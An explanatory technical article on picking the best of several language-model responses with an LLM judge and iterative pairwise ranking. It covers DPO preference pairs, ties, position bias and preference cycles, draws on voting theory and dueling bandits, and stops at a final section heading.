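# Picking the best of several model responses with an LLM judge and pairwise comparisons

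## Background: from several responses to one preference pair

Pairwise selection with an LLM judge is a way to pick the best of several responses that a large language model (LLM) has written to the same prompt. A second language model, the judge, reads two responses at a time and judges which is better, and a tournament rule combines these verdicts to pick a single winner. Developers use the method to build training data and to choose which answer to return when a system writes several.

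Judging one pair of responses takes little compute, but the compute needed to compare every response with every other grows quickly with the number of responses. Iterative pairwise ranking needs fewer comparisons because it keeps a current winner and compares it with one new response at a time. Its result is reliable only if the judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. A few definitions, most of them older than language models, specify what consistency means here.

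### Why developers sample several responses

A language model samples each token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt usually gives a different response on each run. Because some responses are better than others, developers can use them to train the model. They sample L responses to a prompt, called *candidates*, pick a good one and a bad one, and train the model to favour the good one. The prompt together with its chosen and rejected responses is a *preference pair*.

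In open-ended writing, a reference answer is rarely the only best one, as the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) points out. Training on a single good answer is simpler, but it gives the model one target to copy, while a preference pair teaches it that one response is better than another. For instructions with a hard constraint, such as a length limit, the rejected response also gives the model an example of breaking the constraint.

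The candidate responses often come from the model being trained. Developers could instead reuse an old collection of pairs, but that collection stays fixed while the model changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which each round uses fresh samples from the current model. It proves, for a simplified class of models and large enough batches, that each round makes the next round's pairs more informative.

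Drawing more than two candidates helps in two ways. First, a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. This matters because training on pairs gives no direct push towards good responses that are missing from the pairs, a limit that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives from the training objective. Second, two random responses from a capable model may be about equally good, in which case the pair provides little training signal, while the best and worst of a larger sample tend to differ more in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, deliberately lowers the quality of rejected responses to widen this gap.

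The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a typical procedure in full. The developers sampled four responses per prompt and had another language model grade each one. For most prompts, it graded helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The response with the highest grade became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one, with ties broken at random. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the highest grade was above 6 and at least 2 points above the lowest. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not just learn to prefer longer or shorter responses.

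*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also graded its own model's samples automatically, for lack of resources to collect human labels. Its length rule is the opposite, requiring the chosen response to have the longer final answer. If the top-ranked candidate fails that test, the next-best eligible one replaces it. A preference pair can therefore reflect the filters used to build it as well as a judgement of quality.

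### What DPO does with a preference pair

The usual destination of such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a replacement for a longer procedure. That procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a scoring model to human comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains on the pairs directly. It does so by minimising this loss:

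$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

D is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. Each pair has a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected one y_l (l for loser). The model in training is π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The fraction ρ_w = π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) is the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of the chosen response, and ρ_l is the same fraction for the rejected one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The positive number β sets how strongly the method keeps the model near its reference.

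At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the two log-ratios becomes 2 log 2, about 1.39. With β = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.41, but with β = 0.1 it falls only to about 0.63. With a smaller β, the model therefore has to move further from its reference to reach the same loss.

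Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Rafailov and colleagues show that the push is stronger when the model currently ranks the rejected response higher. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* that the loss can therefore fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls more.

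The formula also doesn't account for uncertainty about the labels or the size of the quality difference, so it treats a narrow win and a clear one the same. If the selection step labels the worse response as chosen, training pushes the model towards that response.

### Scores and comparisons

In the original description of DPO, people compared two responses per prompt. Developers with several responses to each of many thousands of prompts usually want an automatic way to judge them. They can score each response separately or compare responses two at a time.

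The standard tool for scoring is a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. Developers train it on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry statistical model (1952), which sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) describes scoring every candidate, then taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

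Scores rank the candidates consistently, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The order of the candidates does not matter, since the model reads each one alone. Scoring L candidates takes L evaluations, and the same scores determine both the chosen and the rejected response.

Chen and colleagues argue that reward models are accurate on tasks close to their training data and generalise poorly to unfamiliar ones. A reward model trained mostly on chat may still give legal summaries confident-looking scores, and the resulting ranking could be wrong throughout. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, also point out that a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), even if the people behind the data really have them. Better training data would not remove this limit. DPO shares it, because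 the quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) in its loss acts as a Bradley–Terry score.

The alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, or that they tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They also used the name for single-answer grading, in which the model scores one response, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe. For selection, whether a model scores or compares responses matters more than whether it is a reward model or a prompted language model, because a prompted model that scores responses from 1 to 10 still produces a ranking.

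Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, observe that humans often find it easier to choose between two options than to score each one, and they ask whether the same holds for language models. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give the example of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is better instead of asking for their prescription. Two solutions may each look plausible alone, but reading them side by side draws attention to the step where they differ. Zheng and colleagues add that scoring responses one at a time may miss subtle differences, and that the scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

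*RRC* (2026) argues that developers usually train judges of this kind to give comparative verdicts, so they are suited to that task. A developer who wants a number has to get it indirectly, from the probability the judge assigns to the token that names the winner. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, those probabilities often collapse to near 0 or 1, which makes them poor scores.

Pairwise comparisons do not need a common scale, but unlike scores, they do not guarantee a consistent ranking. A judge compares A with B, B with C, and A with C separately, so it may prefer A to B and B to C but still prefer C to A.

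### Three responses and their possible verdicts

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a model writes three responses, A, B and C. A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the friendliest. They rank as follows on each aspect:

| Aspect | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A judge that considers only accuracy prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. These preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if the judge prefers one response to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. They rank the responses A, B, C, and A is the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate that beats every other in direct comparison.

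Now suppose a judge weighs all three aspects and picks whichever response is ahead on two of them. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. This loop is a *preference cycle*. No ranking of the three responses agrees with all the verdicts, and there is no Condorcet winner, since each response loses once. The cycle arises even though the judge correctly applies the same sensible rule in every comparison.

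The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this pattern to a 1785 essay on voting by Nicolas de Condorcet. If three equal groups of voters replace the three aspects, each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes a version closer to a single judge, in which choices can be systematically intransitive when the options have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons.

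The choice of definition matters in practice when the judge may declare ties. The encyclopedia counts an option as a Condorcet winner even if it only ties with some of its rivals. Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition when they assume that one candidate is superior to all others, so a response that beats B and ties with C does not qualify.

Cycles can arise even if the judge would repeat each verdict exactly. A separate requirement is *symmetry*, which means that the judge picks the same response whichever of the two comes first in the prompt. If it picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, it has favoured the first position, and the pair has no settled winner. A general tendency to favour the first response, or the second, is called *position bias*.

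Transitivity and symmetry are independent. The judge in the cycle above can be symmetric because its rule does not depend on the order of the responses.

The obvious way to find out whether a Condorcet winner exists, without assuming transitivity, is a *round-robin*, a tournament that compares every pair of candidates. Each of the L candidates meets L − 1 others, and this counts every comparison twice, so the total is L(L − 1)/2. Three candidates need 3 comparisons, five need 10, and eight need 28. A developer who also wants to check symmetry has to ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 20 for five candidates and 56 for eight.

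These numbers are small for one prompt, but a training set may need 100,000 prompts. With five candidates per prompt, a reward model would make 500,000 evaluations, a round-robin would need a million comparisons, and iterative pairwise ranking would need 400,000. Each comparison involves reading two responses.

### Returning the best answer to a user

The same selection problem arises without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n candidate answers to a question (n = L), and the system returns one of them. Guan and Du, who work in this setting, write that generating many candidates is easy with current models and that identifying the best one is often the hard part.

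Much of the evidence on pairwise selection comes from best-of-n work, where researchers can often check directly whether a tournament returned a good candidate. For example, a competition mathematics problem has a correct answer, and a chess engine can rate a suggested move. Preference datasets are full of prompts that don't allow this kind of check, such as requests for a travel itinerary or a condolence letter.

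Best-of-n sampling needs only the winner, but a preference pair also needs a rejected response, which a search for the single best candidate does not by itself supply. A mistake in best-of-n sampling gives one user a worse answer, while the model learns from a mistake in a preference pair.

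## How iterative pairwise ranking finds a winner in L − 1 comparisons

Chen and colleagues at Amazon Web Services proposed iterative pairwise ranking in November 2024 as a way to choose the preferred response for DPO. They wanted to use an LLM judge without comparing every pair of responses, as a round-robin does, so they set out conditions under which most of those comparisons are unnecessary.

### The procedure

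The inputs are a prompt, L candidates in some order, and a judge that answers each comparison with a winner or a tie.

1. Make the first candidate the current winner.
2. Show the judge the prompt, the current winner and the next candidate.
3. If the judge prefers the next candidate, make it the current winner. If the judge prefers the current winner or declares a tie, keep the current winner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidate is left, then return the current winner.

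Every candidate except the first enters exactly once as the newcomer, which gives L − 1 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues use five candidates per prompt by default. Suppose the judge's preferences rank five candidates D, B, E, A, C from best to worst, and the procedure takes them in alphabetical order:

| Comparison | Current winner | Next candidate | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B |
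| 2 | B | C | B |
| 3 | B | D | D |
| 4 | D | E | D |

D wins after four comparisons, although the judge never compared it with A or C. D beat B, which had beaten both of them, so by transitivity D ranks above them too. Four of the ten possible pairs remain undecided (A–C, A–E, B–E and C–E), so the procedure does not produce a full ranking, despite its name. Either B or E could be second best, and A, C or E could be the worst.

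### The assumptions

Chen and colleagues first assume that a Condorcet winner exists. They note that the usual way to find the best candidate is Copeland's method, which picks the one that wins the most comparisons, but this requires comparing every pair. To get by with fewer, they add two assumptions. One is transitivity. The other is symmetry, which they write as

$$W(x, a, b) = W(x, b, a)$$

Here W is the result of comparing responses a and b to prompt x, and the two sides differ only in the order of the responses.

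This formula is right if W stands for the winning response itself, because the same response should win in either order. But judges usually name a position. In the judge prompt that Chen and colleagues print for their evaluations, the verdict is "A", "B" or "tie", where A is the response shown first. When the two responses swap places, a judge that ignores order must change a verdict of "A" to "B", and only a tie should stay the same. A judge that answers "A" both times shows position bias. Code that tests for symmetry therefore has to translate each label back into a response before it compares the verdicts.

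A judge's verdict may also vary from one run to the next. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) uses a version of symmetry that allows for this, p(i, j) = 1 − p(j, i), where p(i, j) is the probability that i beats j. If the first letter in the parentheses marks the response shown first, a response that beats another 70% of the time when shown first must also beat it 70% of the time when shown second.

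The three assumptions overlap, because a judge with transitive preferences and no ties ranks the candidates in a single order, and the top one is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner can also exist when the candidates below it form a cycle, so its existence doesn't imply transitivity. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) makes the same point for noisy comparisons, where transitivity is a strictly stronger assumption than the existence of a Condorcet winner.

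### Why the last survivor is the best

Suppose for now that the judge is symmetric and never declares a tie. If its preferences are also transitive, then after every comparison the judge prefers the current winner to every other candidate so far. This is true after the first comparison, which involves only two candidates. Suppose it is true of the current winner w when a new candidate c arrives. If the judge prefers w to c, it remains true of w. If the judge prefers c to w, then by transitivity it also prefers c to all the earlier candidates, so it is now true of c. After the last comparison, the judge therefore prefers the winner to all L − 1 other candidates.

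A shorter argument doesn't need transitivity. If a Condorcet winner exists, it wins its first comparison and every later one, so the procedure returns it even if the judge's preferences among the other candidates are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues therefore assume more than they need, since either transitivity or a Condorcet winner is enough when the judge is symmetric and never ties. The difficult prompts are those where no candidate beats all the others, because of a cycle or ties.

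No method can guarantee finding the best of L candidates in fewer than L − 1 comparisons. Each comparison produces at most one loser, so after L − 2 comparisons at least two candidates have never lost, and either could still be the best. *Between the deterministic and non-deterministic query complexity* (Gerbner, 2019) gives this argument and notes that the minimum is the same for someone who already knows the best element and only has to prove it. Even a good guess from a reward model would therefore not reduce the number of comparisons needed to confirm the winner.

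Any schedule that drops each candidate after its first loss takes the minimum of L − 1 comparisons, and single elimination is another example.

Finding the best response in L − 1 comparisons requires every verdict to be correct. *Minimum and maximum against k lies* (Hoffmann, Matoušek and colleagues, 2010) cites a result that if up to k answers may be false, finding the smallest (or largest) of L elements takes (k + 1)L − 1 comparisons in the worst case. For five candidates and one possible error, this is nine comparisons instead of four. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that the task becomes impossible if the answer to a particular question can be wrong every time it is asked. That could easily happen with an LLM judge, which may overlook the same mistake in a proof on every reading.

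### Ties

Chen and colleagues report many ties at every step, which they attribute to all five candidates coming from the same model. Under their rule, the current winner stays after a tie, so if all four comparisons end in ties, the procedure returns the first candidate. They argue that this response is still high-quality because it is at least as good as the others.

That would follow if a tie meant equal quality, but a judge may also declare a tie when it can't detect a small difference. Suppose each candidate's quality is a number, and the judge prefers the better of two responses if their qualities differ by at least t and declares a tie otherwise. The final winner can then be worse than the best candidate, but by less than t.

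The current winner's quality never falls, because only a candidate that is better by at least t can replace it. The best candidate either becomes the current winner at some point or ties with a current winner that is less than t below it. In both cases, the current winner is less than t below the best candidate from then on.

With t = 1, a candidate of quality 8.1 followed by one of quality 9.0 produces a tie, and the procedure keeps the first. The claim that the returned response is at least as good as the others is therefore slightly too strong, but the returned response is always within t of the best one, however many candidates there are.

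This depends on keeping the current winner after a tie. If the newcomer took over instead, small losses could add up. Suppose five candidates have quality 9.0, 8.2, 7.4, 6.6 and 5.8, in that order, and each ties with its neighbour. A rule that favours the newcomer would replace the winner at every comparison and return the worst candidate, while the rule of Chen and colleagues returns the best. With L candidates, favouring the newcomer could lower the quality of the result by almost (L − 1)t.

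Among the same five candidates, the best ties with the second best, so the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists fails in the strict sense that Chen and colleagues use. Their transitivity assumption still holds because it only concerns wins. If a judge often declares ties, the method can realistically guarantee only a response within t of the best.

Even this guarantee holds only if the same threshold applies to every pair. If a judge misses a serious factual error in a well-written answer and calls the comparison a tie, the loss can be much larger.

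### Stopping at the first clear verdict

Chen and colleagues name the compute their method requires as a limitation, since a large model has to judge several comparisons for every prompt in the training data. In an appendix, they suggest reducing the compute by stopping at the first comparison that does not end in a tie and returning its winner. They reason that most comparisons between samples from the same model will be ties, so a clear verdict is worth acting on.

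The shortcut can miss the best response even if all the assumptions hold. Suppose three candidates have quality 6, 7 and 9, and the judge detects every difference. Its preferences are transitive and symmetric, and the 9 is a Condorcet winner. But the 7 wins the first comparison, and the search stops before the judge evaluates the 9. If the first candidate instead wins because the second is bad, the only evidence for the returned response is that it beat a bad one. The loss has no limit comparable to t, because a candidate the judge hasn't evaluated may be better by any amount.

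The shortcut saves more comparisons when ties are rarer. Without ties, it always stops after one comparison, but with five candidates in random order, the best one is among the first two only 40% of the time. If each comparison independently has an 80% chance of a tie, the shortcut makes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 2.95 comparisons on average, compared with four for the full procedure. The saving is therefore modest in the situation for which Chen and colleagues propose the shortcut.

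The shortcut is exactly right when the candidates fall into only two levels of quality, such as programs that run and programs that crash, and the judge declares a tie between any two on the same level. The first clear verdict must then be between a program that runs and one that crashes, so its winner is as good as any other candidate. With a third level, the shortcut can fail because the first clear verdict may be between a bad response and a mediocre one.

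### Finding the rejected response as well

Chen and colleagues write that the same method can search for the rejected response, but they don't count the comparisons.

The simplest way to find the worst response as well is to make a second pass that keeps the loser of each comparison. This takes another L − 1 comparisons, for a total of 2(L − 1). *Finding the Minimum and Maximum*, a set of lecture notes on algorithms, describes how to save one comparison by leaving the winner of the first pass out of the second.

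A better approach first compares the candidates in pairs. The best candidate must be among the winners and the worst among the losers, so the search for each covers only about half of the candidates. If L is odd, the candidate without a partner joins both groups. Five candidates take six comparisons, with two in the first round, two among the winners and the leftover candidate, and two among the losers and the leftover candidate. For L candidates, the total is ⌈3L/2⌉ − 2, where the brackets mean rounding up. Pohl proved in *A sorting problem and its complexity* (1972) that no method can guarantee fewer.

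| Task and method | Comparisons | L = 5 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | L − 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Best and worst, two full passes | 2(L − 1) | 8 | 14 |
| Best and worst, best left out of the second pass | 2L − 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Best and worst, pairing first | ⌈3L/2⌉ − 2 | 6 | 10 |

Over 100,000 prompts with five candidates each, pairing first would take 600,000 comparisons, against 800,000 for two full passes.

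A developer who has already run the ordinary procedure can also save some comparisons when searching for the worst candidate. A candidate that has won at least once can't be the worst, so the second search only needs to cover those that never won. If the order is random and there are no ties, the two searches together average about 6.2 comparisons for five candidates and 11.8 for eight. For small L, that is nearly as few as pairing needs, and the total is never more than 2L − 3.

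Pohl's result assumes a strict order, and ties make pairing less attractive. Suppose t = 1 again and four candidates have quality 7.2, 7.0, 8.1 and 9.0. Two full passes choose the 9.0 and reject the 7.2, which is a useful pair. If the candidates are paired in this order instead, both first-round comparisons end in ties. Because the first response stays in a tie, the 7.2 and the 8.1 go to the winners' group, and the 7.0 and the 9.0 go to the losers' group. The 7.2 then ties with the 8.1 and stays, and the search among the losers finds the 7.0. This produces a preference pair of 7.2 over 7.0, which DPO would treat like any other pair.

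The loss in the winner's quality can approach 2t, because a tie can cause a loss in the first round and again in the search among the winners. Putting both tied candidates into both groups would prevent the first loss, but if ties are frequent, it would also require many of the comparisons this method saves.

### Origins in dueling bandits

Chen and colleagues say that dueling bandits motivated their method. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options to try to find the best one. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a version in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins, not a score. The outcome is noisy. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey, *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, in which Sui, Zoghi and colleagues add that people's subjective feedback is typically more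 reliable when given as comparisons.

Because the outcomes are noisy, work on dueling bandits defines transitivity in terms of probabilities. Under *weak stochastic transitivity*, if A has at least a 50% chance of beating B, and B has at least a 50% chance of beating C, then A has at least a 50% chance of beating C. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires A's chance of beating C to be at least as high as A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. Some early algorithms, including Interleaved Filtering, relied on the strong version. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes Interleaved Filtering as a simple sequential elimination strategy.

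The algorithm most similar to iterative pairwise ranking is Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays. In its first round, the winner of each match meets an option that has not yet played, until all have played. This takes L − 1 matches, but a match can consist of many duels. The first match is a single duel. In the second, the current winner has to get one win ahead and the newcomer two. In the third, the newcomer has to get three ahead, so displacing the current winner takes more evidence as the round goes on. The algorithm then starts another round with the winner, and repeats this indefinitely. The repeated rounds let it recover from mistakes, and Chen and Frazier prove that the expected number of duels that leave out the best option is finite.

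Iterative pairwise ranking amounts to one such round with a single duel per match. This finds the best candidate if the judge's verdicts are always right. If they are noisy, the best candidate's chance of winning depends on its position in the sequence. With five candidates, it has to win four comparisons if it comes first or second, but only one if it comes last. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the best candidate wins with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% from the first position and 90% from the last.

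### One-pass selection with language models

The same loop was used with language models before Chen and colleagues named it. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) tried to pick the best of 11 models' answers to the same instruction. Their judge was a small model trained to compare two responses, not a prompted LLM. By default they ran it on every pair in both orders, which takes 110 runs for 11 candidates. As an option that needs fewer runs, they shuffled the candidates and made what they call a single bubble sort run. Bubble sort makes repeated passes through a list, and its first pass moves the largest element to the end in L − 1 comparisons.

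Unlike Chen and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues did not assume that the judge gives the same result whichever response comes first. For each comparison, they run the model once in each order and combine the scores, so a pass over 11 candidates takes 10 comparisons but 20 runs of the model.

They also measured how much the single pass gives up. In these tests, one base model per task generated the candidates, and the metrics measure how closely the selected text matches reference texts:

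| Task and metric | Model's default output | Single pass | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| Sentences from given concepts (CIDEr) | 15.48 | 15.93 | 15.86 |
| Chinese–English translation (BLEU) | 19.29 | 20.36 | 20.47 |

The single pass achieved nearly all of the improvement on summaries and translation, and on the sentence task it did slightly better than comparing all pairs. Jiang and colleagues also tried repeating the pass and returning the response that won most often. Beyond a certain number of comparisons, comparing different pairs worked better than making further passes. These results are encouraging for the one-pass method, but they come from a judge trained for each task and from comparisons that used both orders. A prompted judge that reads each pair once, in one order, may well lose more of the improvement.

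Search systems also use pairwise comparisons. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), a survey, describes systems that give a language model a query and two documents and ask which document is more relevant. To avoid comparing every pair, some use bubble sort or heap sort to move the most relevant documents to the top. They usually need several top documents, so a single pass that finds only the best one isn't enough.

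Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use the loop for best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses. Their judge is a reward model that reads two responses and outputs 1 or 2, so ties are impossible. They shuffle the responses first, as Jiang and colleagues did. Shuffling stops the order from systematically favouring some candidates, though it does not make a noisy judge more accurate. It matters most when the candidates come from different models in a fixed order, because the last model on the list would otherwise need to win only one comparison every time. It matters less for independent samples from a single model, which are already in random order.

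In Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm, the current winner comes first in every comparison, even if the responses are shuffled. A judge that tends to favour the first response would therefore tend to favour the current winner.

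## What preference cycles do to the winner

To isolate the effect of cycles, suppose the judge never declares a tie and always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whichever response comes first. Then the only order that can affect the winner is the *entry order*, the order in which candidates enter the procedure.

### Three candidates in a cycle

In the smallest possible cycle, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three candidates have six possible entry orders:

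| Entry order | First comparison | Second comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B, A, C | A beats B | C beats A | C |
| A, C, B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| C, A, B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| B, C, A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C, B, A | B beats C | A beats B | A |

When three candidates form a cycle, the one that enters last always wins. Each candidate beats one of the other two and loses to the other. The winner of the first comparison has already faced the only candidate it can beat, so it loses to the third.

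If the entry order is random, each candidate in a three-way cycle wins a third of the time, so the two comparisons do no better than a random pick. If the candidates come from three models in a fixed order, the model whose response enters last wins every cycle. Reshuffling the same responses can change the winner even when the judge's verdicts stay the same.

A second full pass that keeps the loser of each comparison, to find a rejected response, also ends with the last candidate, so the same response becomes both chosen and rejected. Such a pair gives DPO no training signal, because the two log-ratios in its loss cancel. Leaving the winner out of the second pass is worse, because DPO would then train the model against the judge's preference. With the entry order A, B, C, the winner is C and the loser of the remaining two is B, so the pair is C over B, even though the judge prefers B to C.

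### Cycles below the best candidate

Many cycles have no effect on the winner. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026), a paper on ranking documents with a language model as the judge, illustrates cycles with six candidates. A beats all the others. B, C and D form a cycle, all three beat E and F, and E beats F. No ranking agrees with all of these verdicts, but A is a Condorcet winner, so iterative pairwise ranking returns it in all 720 entry orders. It would still return A if the other five candidates formed one large cycle.

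Counting all the cycles in a judge's preferences can therefore overstate the risk to the winner, because the count includes cycles like the one among B, C and D.

Only cycles at the bottom of the ranking affect which response is rejected. F loses to every other candidate, so a full second pass always identifies it. If D, E and F instead formed a cycle and all lost to A, B and C, the rejected response would depend on the entry order, but A would still win every time.

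### The top cycle

If no candidate beats all the others, the procedure still can't return just any candidate. Voting theorists worked out which ones it can return, because committees often make decisions in the same way. Someone proposes a motion, someone else proposes an amendment, and the committee votes between the two. The winner of each vote then faces the next amendment. The economist Duncan Black called this "ordinary committee procedure" in 1948. It is iterative pairwise ranking with a majority vote in place of the judge, so results that depend only on which candidate beats which apply to both.

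These results use the *top cycle*, the smallest set of candidates whose members each beat every candidate outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Otherwise, the top cycle has at least three members. In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Miller (2015) shows that the final winner always belongs to the top cycle and that each member wins under some entry order.

The first result holds because the first response from the top cycle to be compared beats any current winner from outside the cycle. After that, only another response from the cycle can replace the current winner.

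For the second result, Miller uses the fact that every member of the top cycle starts a chain through all the candidates in which each one beats the next. If the candidates enter in the reverse order of this chain, each newcomer beats the current winner, so the chain's first member enters last and wins.

Lang, Pini and colleagues, in *Winner Determination in Sequential Majority Voting*, state the same result for schedules of pairwise comparisons that drop each loser, as long as the organiser can choose the schedule. They credit the result to Moulin (1988). They also show that a candidate can win if and only if a chain of wins leads from it to every other candidate.

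Suppose A, B and C form the cycle from before, and all three beat D and E. The winner is whichever of A, B and C enters last, regardless of where D and E enter. In a larger top cycle, the last member to enter doesn't always win, but Miller shows that the first two members to enter never win. One of them loses to the other, and the survivor loses to a member that enters later.

The guarantee is useful when the top cycle is small and its members are about equally good. But the top cycle can contain every candidate, and then the guarantee doesn't rule any of them out.

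### A winner that is worse on every aspect

In the earlier example of the wine-stained jumper, the judge considered accuracy, clarity and tone, and picked whichever response was ahead on two of them. Now add a fourth response, D, which ranks directly below C on every aspect. Miller uses the same pattern of rankings, with voters instead of aspects. To show how large the loss can be, suppose the responses have these scores out of 10:

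| Aspect | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Tone | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 20 | 27 | 6 |

C has the highest total and D the lowest. D is also far behind C on all three aspects, so no weighting of the aspects could justify choosing D over C. But if the responses enter in the order C, B, A, D, then D wins:

| Comparison | Newcomer is ahead on | Newcomer is behind on | Total of the current winner |
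|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | Accuracy and clarity, by 1 each | Tone, by 9 | 27 → 20 |
| B against A | Accuracy and tone, by 1 each | Clarity, by 9 | 20 → 13 |
| A against D | Clarity and tone, by 1 each | Accuracy, by 9 | 13 → 6 |

Each new response wins by a small margin on two aspects and loses by a large margin on the third. The judge counts the aspects each response wins and ignores the margins, so it accepts a loss of 7 points three times. The procedure never compares D with C, the one comparison that would have made the mistake obvious.

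With ties and a fixed threshold t, the returned response was always within t of the best one. There is no such bound with cycles, because the scores in this example could be further apart without changing any verdict.

D wins in only 2 of the 24 possible entry orders, while B wins in 10 and A and C win in 6 each. Shuffling the candidates therefore limits D's wins to about one in twelve prompts with this pattern, whereas a fixed order could make D win on every such prompt.

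The failure requires at least four candidates. If C is better than D on every aspect, C is also better than any third response on every aspect where D is, so C beats every response that D beats. That can't happen in a cycle of three, because the one response that D beats must itself beat C. The failure can occur with Chen and colleagues' default of five candidates.

### Judges that count aspects

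Some selection systems decide comparisons by counting votes on separate aspects. In Guan and Du's tournaments, several prompted models each compare two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and may abstain. The solution with more votes advances, and a coin flip breaks ties. Such a panel can produce cycles even if each member ranks the candidates consistently.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles of this kind in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that scores language models on 57 subjects. They compared models by counting the metrics on which each was ahead. For formal logic, the results of three older models were:

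| Metric | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Time in seconds (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Output length in bytes (lower is better) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If the models entered iterative pairwise ranking from most to least accurate, GPT-3.5 would win despite being the least accurate. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and metrics, so this shows that cycles are easy to find in real measurements, not that three typical models would form one.

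Aspects can also disagree without producing a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues describe a condition called *single-peakedness*, under which the candidates fit on a line, each aspect has a favourite point on it, and candidates on either side rank lower the further they are from that point. Responses might fit on a line from terse to exhaustive if each aspect favours a particular level of detail. With an odd number of aspects and no ties, majority verdicts are then transitive. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

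On such a line, the middle one of any three candidates never comes last on any criterion. Each of the first three jumper responses comes last on one criterion, so they can't be arranged on such a line.

Without a condition of this kind, consistent rankings on each aspect don't guarantee consistent overall verdicts. Miller cites a 1953 theorem by McGarvey that any pattern of pairwise wins can result from a majority vote among consistent rankings. For each pair in the pattern, McGarvey adds two rankings that agree on that pair and disagree on every other, so together they settle that pair's verdict and cancel out on the rest.

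### Why L − 1 comparisons cannot reveal a cycle

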